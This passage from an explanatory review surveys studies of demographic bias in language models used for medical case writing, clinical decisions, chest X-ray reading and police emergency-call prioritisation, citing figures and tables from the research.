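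Chinese models also skew towards men, but their ethnic skew varies by model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues analysed 8,289 cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B written by versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie and Baichuan. In the high blood pressure cases, 79% of Ernie's patients were men, compared with 42% in national data. Ethnic minorities made up 20% of Qwen's patients with high blood pressure, about twice the real share, and none of Baichuan's. Qwen also described 92% of hepatitis B patients as highly educated, compared with 22% nationally.

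Other kinds of medical text have similar problems. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) tested full synthetic health records from seven open models and found significant gender errors for most of 20 diseases. The two consistent exceptions were prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia (a complication of pregnancy), which each affect only one sex. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two small OpenAI models to simulate 250 British patients each, without naming a disease. Both sets differed from the census in age, sex and ethnicity, and neither included very young or very old people.

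Not every test finds a bias. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and colleagues in which GPT's healthcare text was about equally positive and equally subjective for every racial group. That result is compatible with the others, because a model can describe all patients in the same tone and still write most of its sarcoidosis cases about Black women. All the models in these comparisons have since been replaced by more capable ones, which may behave differently.

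### French cases from fine-tuned models

The largest test of models fine-tuned to write clinical cases is *Women do not have heart attacks!* (2025), by Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven open models, with one billion to 13 billion parameters, on 2,048 real French cases. One model, BioMistral, had already had extra pre-training on medical papers. The patients were men in 51% of the French cases and women in 48%.

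Each prompt gave the model an age and a list of findings from a real case, such as vomiting and anaemia for a patient with colon cancer. One third of the prompts described the patient as a man, one third as a woman, and one third gave no gender. The models wrote 100 cases for each combination of model, disorder and type of prompt, or 21,000 in total. French marks gender in many nouns and adjectives, so a program could classify the patients by gender from the grammar. Its labels matched a human reader's in 98% of 350 sampled cases.

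When the prompt gave no gender, 64.4% of the cases were about men, 33.5% were about women, and the rest were unclear. For heart attack, the ratio of men to women was about eight to one. The table shows the published ratios as shares of men, leaving out the unclear cases.

| Disorder | Men in the generated cases | Men among real patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 87% | 47% | +40 points |
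| Depression | 64% | 33% | +31 points |
| Heart attack | 89% | 60% | +29 points |
| Colon cancer | 76% | 50% | +26 points |
| COVID-19 | 79% | 62% | +17 points |
| Ovarian cancer | 13% | 0% | +13 points |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 1% | +10 points |
| Bladder cancer | 83% | 80% | +3 points |
| Prostate cancer | 89% | 100% | −11 points |

Apart from breast cancer, heart attack had the most uneven split between men and women in the generated cases, but the split for sickle-cell anaemia differed most from that of real patients. The cases for the tenth disorder, osteoporosis, also included more men than women, although women make up 70% of real patients.

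The French models shifted nearly every disorder towards men, and reversed the real female majority for depression and osteoporosis. This differs from GPT-4's multiple sclerosis vignettes, which exaggerated an existing majority. For the three cancers tied to one sex, the French models' gender split was less one-sided than in reality.

Stating the patient's gender removed most of the skew, but the models still failed to follow the stated gender in about 12% of cases. The rate was 7.7% for heart attack and 23.8% for breast cancer, where nearly all the failures came from prompts about men. Half of the gendered prompts were about women, so the failure rate for men with breast cancer must have been much higher, though no more than 48%. Ducel and colleagues note that replacing an unusual patient in this way implies that such a patient cannot exist. It can also misgender transgender patients, such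 as a woman with prostate cancer.

### Could the fine-tuning cases explain the skew?

The near-equal split in the fine-tuning data suggests that the extra men come from pre-training but doesn't prove it, because a collection can be balanced overall and still be unbalanced for each disorder. If a quarter of the French cases were about pregnancy or other conditions that only women had, men would make up 51 of the remaining 75 cases in every hundred, or 68%. A model that reproduced those cases faithfully would write mostly about men when the disorder was a heart attack or colon cancer, even if pre-training had added no bias. Ducel and colleagues give the split for each of their three source collections, but not for each disorder.

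The prompts may have contributed too, since the age and symptoms in a real man's case can be clues to his gender. The sampling settings may also have contributed. The researchers left temperature at 1 but limited the model to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, which can exclude the less likely gender altogether.

Two results are consistent with bias inherited from pre-training. All seven models, including BioMistral, wrote more about men than women. The fine-tuned base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B also ignored the stated gender almost equally often, in 10.4% and 10.5% of cases, which agrees with the evidence that post-training leaves many associations in place. But all the models were fine-tuned on the same French cases, so those cases could also explain the similarities.

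Pre-training is a plausible but unproven cause of the skew, because Ducel and colleagues did not measure what the models wrote before fine-tuning and leave the effect of fine-tuning to later work. Researchers could narrow down the explanation by counting the men and women with each disorder in the 2,048 cases and by having the original models complete the same case openings.

### Disease counts in the training text

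Models trained on public text allow a more direct test. In *Cross-Care*, Chen and colleagues tested models from the Pythia and Mamba families, most of which were trained only on The Pile. In those models, any link between a disease and a demographic group must come from that text, the design of the network or chance. For each of the 89 diseases, they compared the models' ranking of groups with a ranking based on mention counts in The Pile.

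For race, the models' rankings agreed poorly with the rankings by number of mentions in The Pile. White people nearly always had the most mentions, but the models ranked Black people first for many diseases. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in The Pile Indigenous people were second from last for 86 diseases. The rankings agreed well only on last place, where both put Pacific Islanders. Agreement was no better for diseases that appeared more often in The Pile. The rankings usually agreed more closely for gender, but agreement tended to weaken in larger models.

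These results count against the idea that a model simply copies how often groups and diseases occur together, but they don't rule out a subtler link to the training text. The Pile contains about 78,000 mentions of white people near "hypertension" and about 45,000 of Black people. If it contains far more mentions of white people overall, a larger share of its mentions of Black people could still be near "hypertension". Yahia and colleagues corrected for how common each word was and found that general stereotypes in models followed word patterns in the training text.

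The sentence probabilities may also be a poor measure of medical associations. Both sizes of Llama 3 that Chen and colleagues tested ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English and Black people first for all 89 in French. Since the top group in each language never changes with the disease, the ranking probably depends more on how well a group's name fits the test sentences than on medicine.

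In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of GPT-4's skewed vignettes. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers used RedPajama, a public collection designed to resemble the data behind Meta's first Llama model. They counted words for race and gender within 50 words of each mention of the 18 diseases in Zack and colleagues' study. Only about 8% of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby.

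GPT-4's vignettes were often much more skewed than the text in RedPajama. RedPajama slightly overrepresented Asian people near mentions of hepatitis B and Black people near mentions of high blood pressure, while GPT-4 heavily overrepresented both groups among patients with those conditions. Sometimes the skews ran in opposite directions. RedPajama underrepresented Hispanic people near mentions of tuberculosis and women near mentions of rheumatoid arthritis, but GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic people in its tuberculosis cases and made 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients women.

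Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of its training text, or learn it indirectly, for example by linking a group with poverty and poverty with tuberculosis. A model that tends to choose the most typical patient would also produce output more extreme than the text. The counts are uncertain, though. In RedPajama, terms for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near these diseases and terms for white people 38%, the reverse of the order in The Pile. The studies covered different diseases and used different word lists, and both counted "black" and "white" even when the words meant colours.

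### Preference training and medical pre-training

Chen and colleagues also tested whether later training brought models closer to real disease statistics. They compared Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B with versions that other developers had trained further, either as assistants or on medical text. The table shows the number of diseases for which each model put a group first in English.

| Model | Further training | Black people first | White people first | Women first |
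|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 70 | 19 | 53 |
| Llama 2 70B | Human feedback | 86 | 3 | 70 |
| Llama 2 70B | Supervised fine-tuning | 65 | 24 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | DPO | 54 | 34 | 79 |
| Llama 2 70B | Medical text | 60 | 29 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 51 | 38 | 42 |
| Mistral 7B | Human feedback | 62 | 27 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 87 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 6 | 83 | 54 |
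| Mistral 7B | Medical text | 74 | 15 | 69 |

Further training could change which racial group a model ranked first while leaving the rest of the ranking mostly intact. The base Mistral model mostly ranked Black people first, and after supervised fine-tuning it almost always ranked white people first. Its rankings still had an average correlation of 0.92 with the base model's, because the correlation compares all 15 possible pairs among the six racial groups. If the top two groups for a disease swap places, only one pair is reversed, and the correlation for that disease falls from 1 to 0.87. A study that reported only the correlation would therefore miss most of the change in which group came first.

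None of the changes made the models accurate. For race, the correlation with real prevalence stayed near zero or slightly negative in every version of both models. For gender, the published correlations imply that the base Llama 2 put men and women in the right order for three of the 15 diseases with usable statistics. The version trained on medical text got six right, and the version trained on human feedback got ten, one more than a model would get by always putting men first.

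The results for training on medical text matter most to hospitals, because suppliers often present this training as a way to make a general model suitable for medicine. The training changed the rankings of groups by disease rate, but the new rankings still did not match the real pattern. One likely reason is that medical papers discuss individual diseases and treatments much more often than they compare how common a disease is across groups.

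Almost all the further training in the table shifted the models towards women, as post-training did in OLMo's stories about workers. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were also post-trained, mostly described men when they wrote about patients with heart disease. So a shift towards women in one kind of text may not carry over to another.

### How OLMo represents a patient's gender

Ahsan and colleagues looked inside OLMo to find where a disease name turns into a patient's gender. Using activation patching, they took the activations for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and put them in place of those for the disease name in a vignette prompt. They measured the effect as:

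rewrite score = (new probability of "Male" − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If the probability rose from 10% to 55%, for example, the score would be 0.5, because the change covered half of the possible increase.

Copying activations had the largest effect at a single layer near the middle of the network, at the last part of the disease name. When the researchers doubled the strength of the copied activations, the model wrote every patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis as a man. In one example, the patient's name and gender changed while the medical history stayed almost the same.

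Ahsan and colleagues made OLMo describe patients as male by inserting its activations from the word "prostate", taken from a prompt about prostate cancer. This worked as well as using activations from the word "Male". Outside medicine, they tested sentences in which OLMo had used "she" for workers such as nurses and secretaries. Amplified activations from "prostate" switched OLMo to male words in 25 of 26 sentences. The model therefore seems to use much the same internal representation of gender for patients and for workers. Race was harder to change and depended on several layers.

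A model that uses the same representation of gender across subjects need not learn gender separately for medicine, so general pre-training plausibly affects its medical text. But because the experiment tested only the finished assistant, it shows where OLMo represents a patient's gender, not when OLMo learned to associate sarcoidosis with women. OLMo's pre-training text is public, so researchers could test the base version and count mentions of the same diseases in that text.

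### Equal shares or real prevalence?

The right mix of male and female patients depends on what the cases are for. The French models made 89% of heart attack patients men, which is too many whether the target is an equal split or the real share of 60%. They made 83% of bladder cancer patients men, which is close to the real share but far from an equal split, so whether that result counts as biased depends on the target.

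Ducel and colleagues reject both an equal gender split and real-world figures as a general ideal. An equal split ignores biology, most obviously for prostate and ovarian cancer. Real-world figures partly reflect who gets a diagnosis, and doctors are more likely to miss heart attacks in women, and depression and osteoporosis in men. Even when the figures are accurate, the differences between women and men may have social causes. For example, women are more exposed to violence and financial insecurity, which raises their risk of depression.

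Hansen and colleagues also argue that no single distribution is ideal. Matching the population could make small groups, such as Pacific Islanders, disappear from a model's output. The same problem arises with rare patients in a teaching collection. Men make up 0.7% of breast cancer cases in the French statistics, so a random set of 100 cases would include no men about half the time. Students might then never learn that men can have the disease, but an equal split between men and women would mislead them into thinking it is common in men.

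A developer who uses generated cases to train a diagnostic model faces a similar choice. Cases that match the real proportions of each group help the model estimate how likely a disease is, but they may include too few examples of how the disease presents in the less common group. The developer could generate equal numbers of cases for each group and then weight them to restore the real proportions.

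No single default suits all these uses, so Ducel and colleagues recommend that whoever builds a set of cases choose the mix of patients and state their demographics in the prompts.

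## Do inherited biases change medical decisions?

Language models sometimes recommend different care for patients who differ only in race, income or another personal detail, but the results vary widely between tests. An experiment with very small models shows that pre-training text can affect which patients a model links with opioid painkillers. Most other studies tested finished systems, so they cannot show where a difference came from. Nearly all the evidence comes from models' answers to written cases or readings of stored images, not from patient outcomes.

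### Opioids and the choice of pre-training text

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) varied pre-training directly by training nine small models from random weights, using three network designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three text collections. HC4 consists mostly of biomedical papers, while SlimPajama and FineWeb contain general text, mostly from the web. Each model trained on 89 billion word-pieces.

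The researchers took medical exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the first mention of pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They then measured how naming the patient's ethnicity changed the probability of each of nine opioids as the next words:

ratio = P(drug | case with the ethnicity) / P(drug | same case without it)

An opioid counted as over-prescribed for a group if its median ratio across 72 cases was significantly above 1, and as under-prescribed if it was significantly below 1. The net score was the number of over-prescribed opioids minus the number of under-prescribed ones. For example, a group with six over-prescribed opioids and two under-prescribed ones would have a score of +4.

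| Patient described as | Network design | HC4 (medical) | SlimPajama (general) | FineWeb (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | GPT-2 | +4 | −7 | −7 |
| White | Llama 3 | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| White | Mistral | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Llama 3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |

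The training text often changed whether the score was positive or negative. In the GPT-2 design, the score for Black patients was +2 after training on HC4, −7 after SlimPajama and −8 after FineWeb. The pattern was more consistent across designs for elderly patients, with scores of −2, −4 and −2 for the three models trained on HC4 and +3, 0 and +5 for those trained on SlimPajama. The network design also mattered, since the score for American Indian patients after training on FineWeb was −9 in one design and +8 in another.

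This is the most direct evidence that pre-training text affects associations between patients and treatments, because the design and the amount of text stayed the same. The text was not the only difference, though, because each collection also had its own tokenizer, the program that splits words into pieces, which can affect the probability of a long drug name. Comparing each model with itself removes much of this problem. Chance is harder to rule out, because each combination of design and text had only one model.

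The scores are also a poor measure of the size of the disparities, because an opioid that became 1% more likely counts the same as one that became twice as likely. A disparity is a difference between groups' scores, so a positive score alone doesn't mean that a model favours a group. The Llama model trained on HC4 had positive scores for all seven ethnic groups, including +3 for white patients and +9 for American Indian patients, so naming any ethnicity may have made it more likely to mention opioids.

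These models had at most 179 million parameters and no fine-tuning. They were too unreliable to use for treating patients; one continued a case of worsening chest pain with a prescription for an antibiotic. The experiment shows that pre-training text can create such differences, but it does not show that they remain after a model is fine-tuned into an assistant.

### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

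The largest test of finished models used emergency cases. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mount Sinai's account of its own research, reports that Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

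| Recommendation | Patients who received it more often |
|---|---|
| Urgent care or invasive procedures | Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients |
| Mental health assessment | Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients |
| Advanced scans, such as CT or MRI | High-income patients |
| No further tests | Low-income patients |

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later article that reviews the study, reports a roughly six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups, with the patterns appearing in all nine models. The differences did not match what doctors would recommend, according to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco.

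The difference in scans is the clearest allocational harm. The other differences meant more care for some disadvantaged groups, which can also harm them. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a mental health referral can delay the search for a physical cause.

The importance of these differences depends on how common each recommendation was to begin with. A sixfold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 6% of patients or from 10% to 60%. With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions only "occasionally".

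The labels themselves may have affected the results. The details in a written medical case usually matter to the diagnosis, so a model may treat a stated sexual orientation as a clue even when the researchers added it at random.

### Pain decisions in newer models

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found that a patient's race or sex had almost no effect on how language models treated pain. Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so a model that learned this pattern from its training text would rate their pain lower or offer weaker drugs. The study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open models of up to 501 billion parameters.

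Most configurations answered six cases written for the study and 50 from Q-Pain, an existing set written by a clinician. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. For the Q-Pain cases, they also chose a low or a high dose. Each case had versions in which the patient was a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some versions stated race and sex, while others suggested them through a name.

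None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests across the whole study. With a less strict correction, applied within each configuration, six were significant, and in all six the model gave Black patients a higher pain rating or more opioids. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning turned on, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

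The choice of model or setting changed the Q-Pain answers much more than the patient's identity did.

| What changed | Largest difference in pain rating | Largest difference in share given the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's race or sex | 0.17 points | 10 percentage points |
| Reasoning effort in OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, from low to high | 0.38 points | 19 percentage points |
| The model or its settings, for the same white male patients | 0.79 points | 87 percentage points |

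The pain ratings are strong evidence against a large bias in this task, because they rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point on the Q-Pain cases. The opioid decisions are weaker evidence, because differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often models offered the drugs remain possible on the same cases. About half of the configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of white men, so a weak preference would rarely have changed the decision.

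In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Copied ratings can't reveal bias and could have made the results misleading, so Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating from the main tests.

The models in this test had all been through post-training. Young and Matthews note that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had not, did treat some combinations of race and gender differently when other researchers tested them on Q-Pain in 2021. Post-training may have reduced the bias, but the newer models also differ in size and pre-training data. The small models that Maslenkova and colleagues trained cannot show whether post-training made the difference, because their test could detect a slight change in the probability of a drug's name, while this one could detect bias only if the model changed its decision.

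A null result for these cases also does not apply to every model or medical question. In the study of Chinese models, Liu and colleagues found that a version of Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication and more often suggested transferring uninsured patients to another hospital. Young and Matthews tested newer Qwen models, among others, and found no consistent difference between women and men.

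### How often do answers change by chance?

A model may give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers can measure this variation, called the noise floor, by repeating the prompt and counting how many pairs of answers differ. If 15% of answers change when the patient's race changes, but 13% change when the prompt is repeated exactly, race may account for only about 2 of those 15 percentage points.

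For every configuration, Young and Matthews measured the noise floor, which is how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often, with a median excess of half a percentage point. They also cite tests of a clinical AI agent in which the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Decisions about controlled drugs were among the least stable.

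In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions, each in one version with no demographic label and six versions with an added opening, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. This high rate is hard to interpret because the study did not subtract the rate at which answers changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Some openings also contradicted the question, because the method could add a 45-year-old patient to a question about a newborn.

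Two of the six models were trained for medicine. Of the six, MedGemma 27B changed the fewest answers (16.0%) and OpenBioLLM 8B changed the most. Medical training therefore did not have a uniform effect, but the two models also differ in size and base model, and Purkayastha and colleagues did not test the effects of those differences.

Emergency triage tests also give mixed results. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adapting language models to triage, from further pre-training to placing examples in the prompt, and tested combinations of race and sex. Young and Matthews cite it as finding gaps between those groups. Their earlier triage study found that five commercial models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their decisions when the patient's gender changed.

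### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

Medical images allow a different test, because a later expert reading can show whether the model missed a disease. CheXzero learned to match chest X-rays with radiologists' reports on them, much as CLIP matches images with captions. It can look for a disease by comparing an X-ray with a short text naming the disease. It does not generate text, but its diagnoses come directly from what it learned by matching images and reports, with no fine-tuning on disease labels.

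Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from the CheXpert collection. For each demographic group, they measured how often the model and the radiologists called patients with a disease healthy. CheXzero was about as accurate overall as the radiologists, or better, on the three conditions the study presents in most detail. But its rates of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, with the largest gap between white men and Black women.

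A larger test used MIMIC, a collection of about 357,000 X-rays from Boston. CheXzero wrongly gave a clean result most often to women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and the error rate was even higher for some combinations, such as Black women. Among women, it differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest adults and those over 80.

Rates of missed disease also differed between groups in PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. The rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the rates for the youngest and oldest adults differed by more than 20 points for 45. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, but only 163 X-rays showed one, and probably very few of those were of young adults.

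The groups with the most missed disease tended to have the fewest false alarms. This suggests that the model gave those groups lower disease scores in general, not that it was less accurate on their X-rays. Suppose a model classifies patients as ill when their score exceeds 50, and gives young patients scores 10 points lower than older patients with similar X-rays. It will miss more disease in young patients but raise fewer false alarms. A lower cut-off for young patients could even out the missed diagnoses. Real differences in how severe or common a disease is at each age could produce a similar pattern.

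Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal representations of X-rays. It identified women with an AUC of 0.92, adults aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The radiologists were barely better than chance at identifying race from the same X-rays. CheXzero could have used this demographic information as a shortcut, but the test does not prove that it did.

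The comparison with radiologists is less certain than its p-values suggest. Some are below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is implausible for 666 X-rays. The calculation probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same X-rays as independent data. Black patients make up only about 5% of the full CheXpert dataset, so the comparison by race may be based on a few dozen images.

CheXzero was trained without disease labels, so the bias cannot come from labels used in fine-tuning. It could come from the reports, since radiologists may describe the same abnormality differently for different patients. But Yang and colleagues did not retrain the model on changed reports, so they could not separate the effect of the text from that of the images.

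### Examples placed in a prompt

A hospital can adapt a commercial model by including example images with correct answers in the prompt. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested how those examples affect different groups when GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are used to detect skin cancer in photographs and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.

When cancer was more common among the examples from one group, the models usually predicted it more often for new patients from that group. Changing the examples could create a difference of up to 30 percentage points between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. The largest difference between women and men in the X-ray task was about 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was stronger for skin because the models easily recognised skin tone but were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray.

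Giving the models examples with the same cancer rate in both skin-tone groups did not guarantee balanced predictions. GPT-4o's predictions differed little by skin tone until it received these examples, after which it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often in dark-skinned patients. Gemini had a gap of about 20 points without examples, and the examples reduced it only slightly.

Adding more examples to the prompt also made GPT-4o better at classifying dark skin and worse at classifying light skin. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of each, so the mix of skin tones in the prompt does not explain the change. An association from earlier training might explain it, but outsiders cannot inspect the pre-training data of these models. The test set was also small, with 52 images per group, so a gap of 10 points corresponds to about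 five images.

On the X-rays, balanced examples created no clear difference between women and men in GPT-4o or Gemini. The researchers left Claude out of that comparison because it refused to answer so often.

### How common is each result?

Most published studies report some bias. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies published up to January 2025, and four of them reported no significant bias. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found bias in 22 of 24 studies, including 15 of the 16 that looked at gender and 10 of the 11 that looked at race or ethnicity.

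These proportions do not measure how often a model will treat patients unequally, because both reviews mix medical decisions with other tasks, such as writing recommendation letters or drawing surgeons. The larger review also includes studies unrelated to social groups, such as a test of whether a chatbot favoured one professional body's guidelines over another's.

Some of the classifications are questionable too. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than GPT-4 as evidence of bias. That difference matters to patients, but it doesn't show that either model treats groups of patients differently. Young and Matthews describe what appears to be the same study, based on 40 real cases, and report that race and sex had no effect on opioid recommendations.

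The smaller review's counts also conflict with its own table, which describes four studies, not two, as finding no significant bias or only minimal bias. One of the four tested GPT-4 on 45 cases and found its diagnoses about equally accurate for Black, white, Asian and Hispanic patients. A fifth study found no racial bias in diagnosis but found that GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often to older patients.

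Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no bias, according to the smaller review. A study that tests many groups and decisions also has many chances to find a difference, and it can be counted as finding bias even if only one of dozens of comparisons shows one. The reviews are better evidence that bias can occur in many kinds of medical task than of how often or how strongly it affects decisions.

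### Evidence of harm to patients

Suenghataiphorn and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, none of which directly assessed bias in models in actual use. A biased recommendation harms a patient only if a doctor or hospital acts on it. Doctors might ignore a bad recommendation, but they might also trust it too readily, particularly when a case is ambiguous.

The closest evidence on language models comes from an audit of emergency triage, cited by Young and Matthews, that used patients' outcomes to judge whether a change in priority would have been harmful. Mentioning homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Using outcomes is more informative than counting changed answers, but it still only estimates the harm that would have occurred if a hospital had followed the model.

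Real patient records do not necessarily provide evidence of harm either. In a study described in the smaller review, researchers used a medical language model to extract information about seizures from patients' notes. They found that patients with public insurance and those from poorer areas had worse outcomes, but this does not show that the model caused the difference.

Evidence of bias in actual use is stronger for an older kind of software. Young and Matthews point to a commercial algorithm that reproduced racial bias in risk scores for millions of patients. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for how ill people were, so its bias came from what it was built to predict, not from pre-training on general text.

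Harm from language models is hard to measure, partly because each step between the recommendation and the patient can shrink the effect. Suppose a model recommends scans for 50 fewer of 1,000 low-income patients than it would if they were rich. If doctors follow the model half the time, 25 fewer patients are scanned, and if one in 20 of those scans would have found something serious, about one serious diagnosis is missed. A hospital would probably need records of many thousands of patients to tell that apart from chance, but across a national health system the same bias could affect hundreds of people.

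## What bias has been measured in policing and other security tasks?

Language models sometimes make different police and security decisions when only a person's religion, gender, race or country changes, mostly when the facts leave room for judgement. These differences are usually small, though a few models produce large ones, and some of the differences go against familiar stereotypes. Almost all the tests examined finished models without comparing them to their base models, so the results cannot show whether a bias began in pre-training.

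### Emergency calls to the police

Guey and colleagues built their minimal pairs from 15 emergency calls, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. In the religion and race pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect, and the other did not. In the gender pairs, the caller, victim or suspect was a woman in one version and a man in the other. Eleven models classified every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which gave 19,800 answers.

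The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They used the five-level priority scale, which the researchers adapted from a system in American call centres. At level 4, officers go immediately to a crime that is happening or has just happened. The researchers prompted the models to judge only by the incident itself.

The table shows the average size of the shift in priority between the two versions of a call, regardless of direction, so increases and decreases do not cancel out.

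| Detail that changed | Average shift, both languages | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

A shift of 0.193 would mean the religious cue changed the priority of about one call in five, if every change were exactly one level in the same direction. An agency that tested only in English would have found about half the gender bias that the models showed in Mandarin.

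The type of call mattered more than the type of cue. Six of the 15 calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. Their average shift was 0.015, because the models chose level 4 whoever was involved. The average for the other nine calls was 0.207. Of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, 34 had a shift of at least half a level, all of them from those nine calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which human dispatchers were less accurate when the incident was not in progress (83%) than when it was (93%).

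The published significance tests probably overstate how certain the smaller shifts are. The researchers set the temperature to zero and varied only the caller's opening and closing phrases. They used each of ten pairs of phrases three times, so the 30 runs are closer to ten independent tests than to 30.

### The abandoned bag and the monument

The same religious cue raised the priority of the call about a backpack left at a subway station but lowered the priority of a call about a man with a backpack standing near a monument for 30 minutes.

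| Call | Average shift in English | Average shift in Mandarin | Largest shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned bag | +0.385 | +0.227 | Ernie, +0.967 in English; UI-TARS, +1.000 in Mandarin |
| Man at the monument | −0.233 | −0.261 | Claude, −1.667 in English and −2.000 in Mandarin; DeepSeek, −1.533 in Mandarin |

Nine of the eleven models showed the increase for the bag in English, and eight did in Mandarin. The decrease for the monument came from a few models, and without Claude and DeepSeek, its Mandarin average would have been slightly positive, at about +0.07.

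These results count against the simple explanation that models absorb a stereotype linking Muslims with terrorism and then exaggerate it. Both calls involve a man with a backpack in a place that a terrorist might attack, so the stereotype should raise the priority of both. Post-training that only weakened the stereotype would make both increases smaller, but would not turn either into a decrease.

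Some models may treat the monument call as a sign of the caller's prejudice, which could explain the decrease. The man at the monument is only standing there, while an unattended bag could be dangerous whoever left it. A model would react this way only if it had learned the stereotype, so the decrease does not show that the association is absent. Guey and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with only one call of each kind, the difference could also come from the wording.

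Raising the priority can send armed officers to confront a man because of his religion, and lowering it by two levels can delay the response to a real threat. The study did not establish which level was correct, so it cannot show whether the cue made the models' decisions worse.

A single test item can strongly affect a model's overall bias score. The monument call accounts for more than half of Claude's total shift across all 15 calls and both languages. Claude had the second-highest average shift (0.221), after DeepSeek (0.269), and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest (0.033). Neither the American nor the Chinese models were consistently more biased.

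### Female victims and Black suspects

Models tended to give female victims higher priority than male ones. When a caller reported being followed home at night, the priority was 0.267 levels higher for a woman than for a man in English and 0.368 levels higher in Mandarin, and no model gave the man higher priority. Models also treated a report of bruises on a neighbour as more urgent when the neighbour was a woman. Women may face a greater risk in such situations, so equal priority is not obviously the right standard. The models treated a woman holding hostages at a gym as just as dangerous as a man doing the same.

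Mentioning that a suspect was Black had mixed effects. In English, it raised the priority of a call about a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar by 0.116, but it lowered the priority by 0.220 when the caller had been followed home. Seven of the eleven models lowered the priority in the second case. Guey and colleagues cite research on human dispatchers that found the opposite tendency. They suggest that post-training may have overcorrected the models, but they cannot confirm this with their data.

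The comparison calls left out the suspect's race instead of describing a white man, so some of the shift may be a reaction to any mention of race. A bias in favour of Black suspects that lowers a call's priority could also leave the frightened caller, a possible victim, waiting longer.

### Doorbell videos

Tests on real footage give different results from tests that change a single detail, because real videos differ in many ways at once. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras.

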